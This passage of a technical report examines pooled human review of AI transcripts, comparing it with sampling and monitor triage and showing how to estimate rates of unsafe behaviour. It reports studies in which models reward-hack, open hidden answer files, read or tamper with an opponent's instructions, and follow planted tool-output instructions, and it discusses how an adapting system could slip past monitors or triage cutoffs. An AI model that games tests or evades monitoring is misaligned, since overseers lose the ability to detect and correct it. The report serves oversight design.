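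For one-round designs, their formula gives about 580 pools of roughly 920 transcripts each in the running example. This is a rough guide, since the theorem describes very large collections. Adaptive designs need far fewer tests because they can concentrate on the items most likely to be positive. In these designs, false positives take more tests to correct than false negatives.

Hintze and colleagues also provide efficient algorithms that reach the limits they found. Less is known about the case where positives become rarer as the collection grows. *Exact Thresholds for Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing* (2024) found the exact limits for two common random designs with symmetric errors, but left open how to reach them with an efficient decoder.

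### Decoding counts of objectionable images

The most detailed experiment with noise-tolerant pooling comes from image moderation. In *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation*, Ghosh, Saxena and Rajwade (2023) extended Liang and Zou's work by using a neural network to estimate how many objectionable images a pool contained and by putting each image in four pools.

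They processed 100 images at a time in 50 pools of eight, with each image in four pools and no two images sharing more than one pool. As in Liang and Zou's design, the network merged the images of a pool partway through, but here the later layers produced a count. The early layers processed each image only once, so putting it in four pools did not quadruple the work.

The counts were usually right or off by one. To correct the errors, Ghosh and colleagues looked for a small set of objectionable images that would explain the reported counts as well as possible. Suppose three of an image's pools have a count of one and the fourth has a count of zero. If only that image is objectionable, one count is wrong, whereas if all the images are harmless, three are wrong. One decoder, based on mixed integer programming, had to label each image objectionable or not. Another, CLASSO, gave each image a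 value between 0 and 1 and then applied a threshold.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the method by searching a million images for firearms and 100,000 for knives, at prevalences from 0.1% to 10%. Both decoders found many more objectionable images than two-stage pooling or COMP, which lose every objectionable image in a pool that the network wrongly passes. The network made this error more often at low prevalence, where most positive pools contained only one objectionable image. CLASSO found more objectionable images than the other decoder but raised more false alarms.

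NCOMP also recovered many of the lost images, but its false alarms rose steeply when objectionable images were common, because harmless images then often shared several pools with objectionable ones. Counting the objectionable images in each pool reduces this problem. If a pool of eight contains two, a decoder that uses counts will generally flag only two images, while COMP might flag all eight.

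The method used about 61% of the computation needed to test every image separately, whatever the prevalence. Two-stage pooling used less than this method when objectionable images were rare and more once they exceeded about 5% of the total. It also became slower than this method at a slightly lower prevalence. The table shows the seconds needed to process a million images in the firearms test.

| Prevalence | Each image separately | Two-stage pooling | Overlapping pools with counts |
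|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,899 | 2,081 | 3,004 |
| 1% | 5,899 | 2,353 | 2,992 |
| 3% | 5,899 | 2,925 | 2,991 |
| 4% | 5,899 | 3,152 | 2,988 |
| 10% | 5,899 | 4,315 | 2,984 |

At the prevalence in the running example, overlapping pools took 44% longer than two-stage pooling, so their advantage there was higher sensitivity. They would probably slow a human reviewer even more, since people can't store and reuse what they have read as exactly as a network can.

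Ghosh and colleagues also looked for off-topic images, including kinds that the network had not seen in training. This is closer to the problem of an overseer who doesn't know what unsafe behavior will look like. The task was harder for the network, which wrongly flagged 11% of clean pools, compared with 2% in the firearms test, and often miscounted the off-topic images in pools that had two or more. CLASSO still found more off-topic images than two-stage pooling at prevalences up to 1%, but fewer at higher ones.

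The decoders treat errors in different pools as independent, which Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A network that can't recognize a partly hidden firearm may leave it out of all four counts. The counts then agree with one another, so no decoder can detect the omission.

In a later paper, *Verifiable Deep Quantitative Group Testing*, Grampurohit, Mulleti and Rajwade (2025) trained a small neural network to infer which items were positive from noisy counts. In their simulations, 100 items contained about six positives on average, and each pool held about half of the items. With 35 pools, the network matched or outperformed a standard algorithm that was given the exact number of positives, at every noise level they tested. They did not give the network the pooling matrix, but could reconstruct it from how the network's outputs responded to small changes in the counts.

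Such a decoder could in principle learn that certain errors tend to occur together if its training data included such errors, but Grampurohit and colleagues used only simulated data with independent errors. To train one for human reviewers, a company would first have to find out which mistakes its reviewers have in common.

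## Which outputs to pool, and how pooling compares with sampling and triage

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that transcripts go into pools at random. A company could instead pool similar transcripts, so that unsafe ones are more likely to share a pool. If all ten unsafe transcripts in the running example fall in one pool of 32 and every answer is correct, two-stage pooling takes 345 queries instead of about 628. Each further pool that contains an unsafe transcript adds 32 queries.

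A company that was sure the unsafe transcripts were clustered this way could use larger pools. With pools of 100 and all ten unsafe transcripts in one of them, it would need only 200 queries. But if the ten were scattered, it could need as many as 1,100.

### Families and roommates in one pool

The best field evidence on clustering comes from a hospital laboratory in Jerusalem that pooled related samples without planning to. Barak, Ben-Ami and colleagues analyzed five months of the laboratory's coronavirus testing, which used Dorfman's two-stage method, in *Lessons from applied large-scale pooling* (2021). The laboratory tested 133,816 samples in 17,945 pools and used 32,466 tests, 76% fewer than it would have needed to test each sample individually.

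The laboratory began with pools of eight and switched to pools of five when prevalence among the pooled samples rose from about 1% to about 6%. It then alternated between the two sizes. The best forecast of each week's prevalence was the previous week's rate among pooled samples.

Both pool sizes did better than Dorfman's formula predicts. The expected shares of positive pools in this table are calculated from the average prevalence.

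| | Pools of eight | Pools of five |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pools | 14,697 | 3,248 |
| Prevalence | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| Positive pools, expected | 12.8% | 25.7% |
| Positive pools, observed | 9.3% | 22.1% |
| Samples per test, expected | 3.96 | 2.19 |
| Samples per test, observed | 4.59 | 2.38 |

Barak and colleagues attribute the difference to the order in which samples arrived. Colleges and nursing homes sent them in batches, and the laboratory pooled them as they came, so family members and roommates often shared a pool. Between 28% and 29% of positive pools contained two or more positive samples. Random assignment would have produced about 6% for pools of eight and 12% for pools of five. Since the positives occupied fewer pools, the laboratory had fewer to retest. Some of the difference probably arises because the formula uses one average prevalence for months in which infections rose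 and fell.

Clustering also made weak positives easier to find. Pools of eight with one positive sample needed 2.9 more PCR cycles than the sample did alone, close to the expected three. The test's limit was 40 cycles, so pooling should have hidden any sample that needed more than 37 on its own. The laboratory still found many of these samples, which Barak and colleagues call "hitchhikers", typically because a strong positive in the same pool had triggered individual retesting.

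*Evaluation of efficiency and sensitivity of 1D and 2D sample pooling strategies* (Verwilt, Hellemans and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula in which a sample too weak to be detected after dilution is found only if its pool also contains a strong one. This rarely happens when pools are random and prevalence is low. If a company instead pools related transcripts, a blatant violation could lead reviewers to a subtle one in the same pool.

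The number of infections the Jerusalem laboratory missed is uncertain. It retested 1,109 samples from 139 negative pools and found one positive, a weak one. At that rate, it would have missed about 108 positives across all its negative pools, compared with the 2,929 it found. But a single miss in the retest is statistically compatible with a total of anywhere from about 3 to 600, and Barak and colleagues say they could not estimate the false-negative rate. A company that rechecks passed pools this way should be especially careful, because nearly all the transcripts in them will be clean even if reviewers miss every unsafe one.

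### When grouping helps and when it backfires

*Correlation Improves Group Testing* proves a more general result. When positives are very rare and a test becomes more sensitive as viral load rises, pooling related samples finds at least as large a share of positives as random pooling with the same pool size. The number of tests can still go up, because the laboratory retests pools it would otherwise have missed. The paper therefore recommends judging a design by the number of positives it finds per test.

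Suppose a reviewer flags 60% of pools that contain one unsafe transcript and 90% of unsafe transcripts judged singly, with no false alarms. If the ten unsafe transcripts are in ten different pools, the reviewer finds 5.4 of them on average, using about 505 queries. Now suppose they are in five pools, two in each, and each transcript independently has a 60% chance of being noticed. The reviewer then flags 84% of those pools and finds 7.6 unsafe transcripts on average, using about 447 queries.

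In a more extreme case, the reviewer never notices a lone unsafe transcript in a pool but always notices two. Scattering the ten unsafe transcripts would then take only 313 queries but find none of them, while putting them in pairs would take 473 and find nine. Comparing the designs by number of queries alone would therefore favor the worse one.

This example assumes the reviewer has a separate chance of catching each of the ten transcripts, which may be unrealistic when they are related. Putting related transcripts in one pool can cause two problems that don't arise with a PCR machine. If all ten involve the same evasion and the reviewer doesn't recognize it, one wrong answer misses them all. Positive pools also become rarer. With all ten in one pool, the right answer is "yes" for one pool in 313 instead of about one in 32, which could strengthen the low-prevalence effect.

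### What corresponds to a household

People in one household infect each other. *Correlation Improves Group Testing* cites an average chance of 16.6% that an infected person passes the coronavirus to a given household member. Problems in transcripts can instead be correlated through a shared cause, such as a task with an exploitable flaw or a user with a harmful aim.

Reward hacking is heavily concentrated in certain tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs across one suite of tasks, but in every run of one task from another suite. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, the rate ranged from 16.3% in one family of tasks to 82.5% in another. If most runs of a task are unsafe, pooling them saves nothing, and reading two or three would probably reveal the problem.

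Sessions may be an even closer counterpart. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the solution hidden in a file they could open. The models remembered earlier games. Three of the five models opened the file at some point, often only after several games, and once a model had opened it, it almost always did so again. A company that stores each game or task as a separate transcript therefore has good reason to pool transcripts from the same session together.

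Model version also affects which outputs to pool. In a wider comparison of twelve models by Roth and colleagues, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of trajectories, while five models never did. But GLM-5.1 tampered with those instructions in only 5.7% of trajectories, so a group of outputs that is useful for finding one behavior may be less useful for finding another.

Transcripts can also be related in several ways at once. *Positively Correlated Samples Save Pooled Testing Costs* (2020) represents people as points in a network, linked if they have contact. An algorithm pools members of densely linked communities together, which is meant to require fewer tests on average than random pooling. A company could link transcripts that share a prompt, user or task and apply the same method.

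Grouping outputs by user seems most natural for detecting misuse, while grouping by task or prompt is probably better for detecting a fault in the model. Pooling runs of the same task also lets reviewers read the shared background only once. No published study appears to compare these groupings for pooled review. All the rates above come from tests that gave models an opportunity to cheat, so clustering could be much weaker in everyday use.

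### Pooling by risk score

If an automated monitor gives each transcript a risk score, a company could review the highest-risk transcripts one at a time and pool the rest. Similarly, the Jerusalem laboratory generally tested hospitalized patients and people with symptoms individually and pooled samples from people without symptoms.

Hwang proved in 1975 that when items have different known risks, the best way to form pools for Dorfman's design is to sort the items by risk and pool neighbors. High-risk pools are generally smaller. The proof assumes that items are independent and answers are correct. Malinovsky and Albert (2021), in *Nested Group Testing Procedures for Screening*, note that sorting is not always optimal even for a slightly modified version of the design, which skips testing the last item of a positive pool if all the others are clean.

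Sorting still reduces the number of tests in that version. Malinovsky and Albert drew risks at random for 100 items and compared the average number of tests with the number needed when every item has the same risk. At an average prevalence of 0.1%, tests fell from 6.3 with equal risks to 5.7 with varied risks. At 10%, they fell from 57.6 to 50.8.

A good monitor could separate risks more sharply. Suppose the 100 highest-scoring transcripts in the running example contain five of the ten unsafe ones. Reviewing those 100 one at a time and the other 9,900 in pools of 45 would take about 542 queries, 14% fewer than pooling all 10,000 at random.

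Pooling the top 100 as well would save still more. At their prevalence of 5%, pools of five need only about 43 queries per 100 items. In Dorfman's design, single review uses the fewest queries only when the risk is above about 31%, and few monitor scores will justify an estimate that high. The better reason to review high-risk transcripts singly is that pooling can miss bad ones.

*Conjectures on Optimal Nested Generalized Group Testing Algorithm* (2018) gives a condition under which no pooling design can beat testing items individually. Individual testing is optimal whenever q₁(1 + q₂) is below 1, where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the safest and second-safest items are clean. Two transcripts with risks of 30% and 60% meet this condition, but two with risks of 30% each do not.

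Weak signals of which transcripts are unsafe add little. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, found that ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's rules for model behavior. If a tenth of transcripts carried a signal of this strength, using different pool sizes for transcripts with and without it would save less than 1% of queries. Reading only the transcripts with the signal would cover about 18% of the unsafe ones.

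### Cheap monitors as a first stage

Monitors often form the first stage of a cascade, in which a low-compute classifier passes suspicious cases to one that uses more compute. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to object detection in images, where a low-compute first layer rejected most of the negatives. As in two-stage pooling, the first stage clears most of the collection with few resources, but a monitor scores each transcript separately and so avoids the dilution that comes from combining them.

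Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested cascades on requests for help with biological weapons. In a cascade, a first classifier passes some requests to a second, larger one. A harmless request takes, on average, the first classifier's compute plus f times the second's, where f is the share of harmless requests that reach the second. With a probe or a lightly retrained model as the first stage, the cascade used less than a tenth of the compute of the large classifier alone and performed about as well. If the second stage is a person, the same formula applies, with human time in place of the second classifier's compute, and f largely determines how much people have to read.

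### The same number of queries

Whether pooling is worthwhile depends on what else reviewers could do with the time. Suppose first that every query takes the same effort and the budget is about 628 queries. As before, reviewers flag 60% of positive pools and 90% of unsafe transcripts judged individually, and they wrongly flag 1% of clean pools.

A random sample of 628 transcripts contains 0.63 unsafe ones on average, and reviewers find 0.57 of them. Pools of 32 cover the whole collection with about 599 queries and, by the product rule for sensitivity, detect 5.4 unsafe transcripts. In triage, reviewers read the 628 transcripts that a monitor ranks highest. If these include a share r of the ten unsafe transcripts, reviewers find 9r.

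Triage therefore beats pooling only if the 628 transcripts the monitor ranks highest include more than 60% of the unsafe ones. The break-even point equals the sensitivity for pools because both designs end with a person judging transcripts one at a time.

| Design | Queries | Unsafe transcripts found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random single review | 628 | 0.6 |
| Random pools of 32 | 599 | 5.4 |
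| Triage, 50% of unsafe transcripts in the top 628 | 628 | 4.5 |
| Triage, 70% in the top 628 | 628 | 6.3 |
| Triage, 90% in the top 628 | 628 | 8.1 |
| Top 100 singly, the rest in pools of 32 | 603 | 7.2 |

The last row assumes that the top 100 contain half of the unsafe transcripts. This mixed design beats triage unless the monitor's top 628 contain more than 80% of them.

Pooling looks much worse if reviewers raise many false alarms. If they wrongly flag 10% of clean pools, reviewing the whole collection takes about 1,470 queries. A budget of 628 queries then covers only 43% of the collection and finds about 2.3 unsafe transcripts, so triage finds more once the monitor captures 26% of the unsafe transcripts.

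### How much monitors capture

In published tests, some monitors were well above the 60% line and others were below it. Reading 628 transcripts corresponds roughly to using a monitor with a 6% false-alarm rate, so results at false-alarm rates of 5% to 10% are the most relevant.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe on more than a million labeled passages from agent conversations. At a threshold that flagged about 5% of harmless conversations, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text, detected 72.7%. Both figures are above 60%, but a language model supplied the labels. The test also covered users who sought help with cyberattacks, not agents that misbehaved on their own.

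Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found larger differences between settings. The best monitor for recognizing high-stakes requests caught 74% of them while flagging about 2% of other requests. The best monitor for predicting whether a model would refuse a request caught 72% of refusals with a false-alarm rate of about 2%, and 78% with a rate of 9%. Triage would probably beat pooling in both cases.

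The third setting was closer to agent oversight. Monitors predicted whether an agent would follow a malicious instruction planted in the output of one of its tools. The three main monitors caught only 53% to 58% of the unsafe cases, even with thresholds that flagged 19% to 20% of the safe ones. A stricter threshold that cut false alarms to 6% could not have caught more, so these monitors fall short of the break-even point. Another monitor ranked individual attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.92, but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms.

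These monitors had to make their predictions before the agent acted, which is harder than judging a finished transcript. Gao also counted ten attempts at a task as one case, and the test had fewer unsafe cases than planned. Still, a high AUROC is not enough to show that triage will work, because the company needs to know how many unsafe transcripts are near the top of the list.

Reviewers also need to check outputs that the monitor did not flag. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people review a sample of these, including kinds on which they expect the monitor to fail. METR compared an AI monitor with a search for unusually high scores as ways to find reward hacks in one set of runs. The monitor missed one hack that the search found, and the search missed two that the monitor found.

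### The same amount of reading

Comparing methods by the number of queries favors pooling, because a pool takes longer to read than a single transcript. The next table uses the reading-cost model, with two minutes to start a query and eight to read a transcript in full. It shows how long pools of 32 would take and what reviewers could achieve by reading individual transcripts for the same time. Pooling finds 5.4 unsafe transcripts in every row, assuming its sensitivity doesn't depend on how thoroughly reviewers read.

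| Reading time per pooled transcript | Hours for pooling | Single reviews in the same time | Unsafe transcripts found by random single review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 349 | 0.3 |
| Half a minute | 141 | 849 | 0.8 |
| One minute | 225 | 1,349 | 1.2 |
| Four minutes | 725 | 4,349 | 3.9 |
| Eight minutes | 1,391 | 8,349 | 7.5 |

Pooling finds more than random single review only if reviewers spend less than about 5.7 minutes on each pooled transcript. If they read every transcript in full, they would do better to review them one at a time. Full reading would presumably raise the sensitivity for pools, but even at 90% sensitivity, pooling would find only 8.1 unsafe transcripts, compared with 7.6 for random single review in the same time.

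For triage to beat pooling, the monitor must still capture more than 60% of the unsafe transcripts, but with half-minute summaries it can do so in its top 849 transcripts instead of its top 628. With one-minute summaries, that list grows to 1,349. If reviewers could judge a pool without reading it, as in joint execution, the list would shrink to 349, and pooling would be harder to beat.

Pooling thus has the clearest advantage when summaries are short but reliable and the monitor is poor. These conditions may not often occur together, because a language model that can summarize a transcript without losing the unsafe detail can probably also score it for risk.

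### When the system under review can adapt

Unlike a blood sample, an AI system might change its behavior if it had information about how people review its outputs. It might also do so without that information if its training rewarded outputs that passed review. METR warns that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it reward hacking also encourages hacking that the monitor cannot detect.

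A company can reduce the value of knowing the design by assigning transcripts to pools at random, after the agents have finished their work, and keeping the assignment secret. No system can then predict which transcripts will be pooled with its own, or adjust its behavior to them. Every transcript also has the same chance of ending up in an easy or a difficult pool.

Random assignment doesn't make unsafe behavior easier to recognize, so it won't help if reviewers would overlook a violation in any pool. It also doesn't hide that review takes place, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that monitoring can change the behavior it measures.

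Grouping and triage are more predictable than random pools because they depend on features such as the task, the user or the monitor's score. Triage is especially vulnerable because a transcript that ranks below the cutoff has no chance of human review. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that even a slightly weaker first stage could give an attacker a significant advantage. In the mixed design above, low-scoring transcripts still go into random pools, where an unsafe one has a 54% chance of detection under the same assumptions. A company that groups transcripts by task could likewise set aside part of its budget for pools drawn at random from the whole collection.

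The published capture rates may overstate how well monitors would do against a system that adapts. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks against their probe, the attacks' estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker, an AI agent, had received no feedback from the probe. They did not establish how well the probe would work against a model that deliberately tried to evade monitoring.

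## Estimating how often unsafe behavior occurs without finding each case

An overseer can judge whether a new model misbehaves more often than the last one, or whether a fix has worked, from the rate of unsafe transcripts, without knowing which ones are unsafe. For example, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts rates of misbehavior before a release and compares the forecasts with later traffic, using about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

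Estimating the rate of unsafe behavior requires only the first stage of two-stage pooling. Reviewers judge each random pool once and count the positive pools, without searching those pools for the unsafe transcripts.

### From positive pools to a rate

A pool of k transcripts is clean with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. If T of m pools are positive, the share of clean pools, 1 − T/m, is an estimate of that probability. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives

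p̂ = 1 − (1 − T/m)^(1/k).

Suppose a company judges 100 random pools of 32 transcripts and three are positive. The estimated rate of unsafe transcripts is 1 − 0.97^(1/32), or about 0.095%, close to the 0.1% in the running example. At a 0.1% rate, 100 queries on single transcripts would have a 90% chance of finding nothing unsafe, compared with 4% for 100 queries on pools of 32.

Ebert, Brlansky and Rogers (2010), in *Reexamining the Pooled Sampling Approach for Estimating Prevalence of Infected Insect Vectors*, trace the idea to three papers from the early 1960s and take their equations from one of them, Thompson (1962). Researchers have since used pooled sampling widely to estimate how many insects carry a disease. Fort Collins, Colorado, tests pools of mosquitoes for West Nile virus every week and bases its mosquito control partly on the results, according to Biggerstaff and Hepworth (2026)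 in *Confidence Intervals for a Proportion Estimated From Pooled Samples*.

The variance of the estimate is approximately

(T/m)(1 − T/m)^(2/k − 1) / (mk²).

In the example, this gives a standard error of 0.055 percentage points, more than half the estimate. The textbook 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side, would extend below zero. In *Improved Confidence Intervals of a Small Probability from Pooled Testing with Misclassification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2013) found that 95% intervals of this kind contained the true prevalence less than half the time in some simulations with ten pools.

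A safer method is to compute an exact binomial interval for the share of positive pools and convert both ends to shares of transcripts with the formula for p̂. Three positive pools out of 100 give an interval of 0.6% to 8.5% of pools, which converts to 0.02% to 0.28% of transcripts. The company would know that unsafe behavior is rare, but 10,000 transcripts could contain anywhere from about two cases to 28.

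The estimator is also biased slightly upward, because a T that is high by chance raises the estimate by more than a T that is low by chance reduces it. For pools of equal size, the correction that Biggerstaff and Hepworth use amounts to adding almost half a pool to m. The correction barely matters with 100 pools, but in one week in Fort Collins, with 108 mosquitoes in 14 pools, a similar one lowered the estimate from 18.9 to 18.1 infections per 1,000.

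A larger bias arises if related transcripts share pools. Family members and roommates often shared the Jerusalem coronavirus laboratory's pools of eight, and the formula gives a prevalence of 1.2% for those pools instead of the actual 1.7%. A company that wants to estimate the rate of unsafe behavior should therefore assign transcripts to pools at random.

### Larger pools for estimating than for finding

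*Group testing as a strategy for the epidemiologic monitoring of COVID-19* (Brault, Mallein and Rupprecht, 2020) derives the pool size that gives the most precise estimate of prevalence for a fixed number of queries. This size is about 1.59/p, where p is the prevalence, and it makes roughly 80% of the pools positive. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the pool size is 1,593, compared with 32 for two-stage pooling. Pools can be this large because a positive one doesn't lead to further reviews.

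The next table shows what is needed to estimate a true rate of 0.1% with a standard error of a quarter of that rate, assuming perfect answers, half-minute summaries and two minutes of overhead per query. The company would need a log of more than 10,000 transcripts.

| Pool size | Queries | Transcripts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,984 | 16,000 | 666 |
| 32 | 508 | 16,300 | 152 |
| 100 | 169 | 16,900 | 146 |
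| 693 | 34 | 23,600 | 197 |
| 1,593 | 25 | 39,800 | 333 |

Pooling reduces the number of queries but not the number of transcripts needed, because an estimate this precise requires a sample with about 16 unsafe transcripts, whatever the pool size. Pools of 1,593 take the fewest queries but more than twice as many hours as pools of 100.

Very large pools are also risky because every pool may be positive, in which case the formula gives a prevalence of 100%. Ebert and colleagues calculate that this happens about 10% of the time with ten pools of the supposedly best size and a true prevalence of 0.1%. Thompson recommended smaller pools than his own formula gave. Ebert and colleagues advise using more than 20 pools of fewer than 100 items each, and aiming for fewer than half the pools to be positive.

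In simulations in *Tracking West Nile virus dynamics using viral loads from trapped mosquitoes*, yes-or-no results from pools of 50 mosquitoes could not be used to estimate a prevalence above 15.5%. Measuring the amount of virus still worked, because it can distinguish a pool with one infected mosquito from a pool with many. Reviewers could avoid the same problem by counting the unsafe transcripts in each pool.

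### When every pool is clean

If no pool is positive, the estimated rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes this point and cites a study that found no cases of one kind of misbehavior in 2,800 runs of OpenAI's o4-mini.

What the company can calculate is an upper bound. If the prevalence is p, all mk transcripts in m pools are clean with probability (1 − p)^(mk). The 95% bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly

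3/(mk).

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the seminal discussion of how to interpret zero observed events. The bound is about 0.11% for the 2,800 clean runs, 3% for 100 clean single transcripts, and about 0.09% for 100 clean pools of 32.

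Imperfect sensitivity loosens the bound, because reviewers may have passed some positive pools. If they flag positive pools with probability s, the bound becomes roughly 3/(mks). With 100 pools of 32, it rises from 0.09% at perfect sensitivity to 0.10% at 90%, 0.16% at 60% and 0.32% at 30%. If sensitivity is below about 3%, 100 passed pools set no bound, since reviewers could easily have passed them all even if every transcript was unsafe.

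Even a small loss of sensitivity can matter if a survey has no margin for error. An online calculator from Ausvet gives the example of 30 pools of ten and a disease with a prevalence of 1%. A perfect test would have a 95.1% chance of finding at least one positive pool, just above the usual standard of 95%. A test with 90% sensitivity would have a 93.3% chance.

The bound also applies only to behavior that reviewers can recognize. Their sensitivity to a kind of evasion they never notice is zero, so no number of passed pools provides evidence about how often it occurs.

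### When false alarms look like a rate

False alarms are a greater danger than misses when positives are rare. Suppose reviewers have a specificity of 98% and judge 100 pools that are all clean. They will flag two on average, and with two flags the uncorrected formula gives a prevalence of 0.063%. The company would conclude that about six in 10,000 transcripts are unsafe when none are. Reviewers would flag three or more of the 100 clean pools about a third of the time, so the three positive pools in the earlier example could all be false alarms.

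Judging more pools would not correct this error and would make the interval around the estimate misleadingly narrow. With 10,000 clean pools, the estimate would still be about 0.063%, but the interval would exclude the true value of zero.

Liu and colleagues give a formula that corrects for both kinds of error. If reviewers have sensitivity s and specificity c for pools, and they flag T of m pools, the estimate is

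p̂ = 1 − ((s − T/m) / (s + c − 1))^(1/k).

The table applies it to three flagged pools out of 100, with 32 transcripts in each.

| Specificity | Estimate at 100% sensitivity | At 90% sensitivity | At 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.095% | 0.106% | 0.160% |
| 99% | 0.064% | 0.071% | 0.108% |
| 98% | 0.032% | 0.036% | 0.054% |
| 97% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering specificity by three percentage points reduces the estimate to zero, while lowering sensitivity by ten points barely changes it. If reviewers flag fewer pools than expected from false alarms alone, the formula gives a negative number, which the company should treat as zero.

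Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in HIV tests of 50,364 newborns in Manhattan, after grouping the results retrospectively into pools of five. Raising the assumed specificity from 99% to 99.5% increased the estimated prevalence from 1.48% to 1.58%. A much larger increase in the assumed sensitivity, from 95% to 99.9%, changed the estimate by only 0.08 percentage points. Specificity matters even more in the running example, where the prevalence is less than a tenth of that among the newborns.

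The company can reduce the problem by adding the second stage of two-stage pooling, which takes only 96 single reviews for three flagged pools of 32. Larger pools also help, because the false rate is roughly (1 − c)/k. Pools of 100 would lower it from 0.063% to 0.02%, provided that reviewers didn't raise more false alarms on larger pools.

### Measuring the error rates with known pools

To use the correction, a company has to know how often its reviewers miss unsafe pools and how often they flag clean ones. It can estimate their sensitivity by adding one known unsafe transcript to each of a set of clean pools and measuring the fraction of these pools that reviewers flag. It can estimate their specificity by giving them pools known to be entirely clean and measuring the fraction they don't flag. The test pools should have the same size and format as the real ones, since dilution can make sensitivity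 depend on pool size, and reviewers should not be able to tell them apart.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval for evaluations in which language models grade other models' answers. The interval combines the uncertainty from the survey with the uncertainty about both error rates. If θ is the true share of positives, the variance of the specificity estimate is weighted by (1 − θ)² and that of the sensitivity estimate by θ².

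Here θ is the share of positive pools, about 3% for pools of 32, so the weights are about 0.94 and 0.001. Suppose the company judges 1,000 real pools, 100 known clean pools, and 100 pools with a planted transcript, and its reviewers have 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Uncertainty about specificity adds about four times as much variance as the survey, while uncertainty about sensitivity adds about 2% as much as the survey. Most of the known pools should therefore be clean. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten examples of each kind, and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

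The rule of three applies to these test pools too. If reviewers flag none of 100 known clean pools, their false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, enough to account for all three flags in the example. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they would have to review about 3,000 clean pools without flagging any.

Known clean pools are also hard to obtain. The company can use transcripts that several people have read in full, but if those people share a blind spot, some "clean" transcripts will be unsafe. Planted transcripts are too obvious. If reviewers flag 95% of planted break-ins but only 40% of the subtler violations in real logs, the corrected rate will be too low. The experiments with probe trials suggest that many planted transcripts can also make reviewers more willing to answer "yes", so the measured error rates might not hold once the planting stops.

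Error rates can also change with the model under review. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality by s + c − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When Gemma 4 31B graded answers to biology questions, it scored 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. Correcting one model's results with error rates measured on another produces a bias proportional to 1/(s + c − 1), and in one of the paper's comparisons, a corrected estimate favored the wrong model with high confidence. If specificity for pools of 32 fell from 99% to 98% between two models and the company didn't notice, the newer one would appear to have three or four more unsafe transcripts per 10,000.

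Some designs try to do without known pools. *Optimal group testing designs for estimating prevalence with uncertain testing errors* (2017) looks for the best designs when sensitivity and specificity are both unknown. Using several pool sizes can help separate prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. At a prevalence of 0.1%, with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, reviewers would flag about 2.4% of pools of four and 12.6% of pools of 128. If all the flags were false alarms, they would flag 2% of pools of either size. This comparison works only if the error rates don't depend on pool size, which is doubtful for human reviewers.

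### Making rare failures common

Pooling can't make up for a shortage of transcripts. To have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behavior that occurs once in a million transcripts, a company needs about three million of them, however it pools them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) avoids needing so many by making the failures more common.

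Researchers can estimate the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to a particular prompt. This probability can be small but not zero. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for only 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests, but when Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. Researchers steer the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They then sample from the steered model and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. Suppose 50 of 500 steered answers are harmful, and each was 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimated rate of harmful answers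 is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.01%. This method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Pooling would add little to this method. The weights differ between answers, so the judge has to identify each harmful answer, not just whether a pool contains one. If a pool had no harmful answers, the judge could clear all of its answers at once, but such pools would be rare because steering is meant to make harmful answers common.

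Importance sampling estimates the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt, which is a poor guide to the rate in everyday use. Rewording one request raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Pooled review of real transcripts estimates the everyday rate directly and, unlike importance sampling, doesn't require access to the model's weights. A company could use pooled review to find the situations in which a model misbehaves, then use importance sampling to measure how likely it is to do so again in each.

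### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

The intervals above assume that the company decides in advance how many pools to judge. If it keeps checking the results and stops when they look alarming, false conclusions become much more likely. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method that lets the auditor choose each case based on earlier results and stop at any time.

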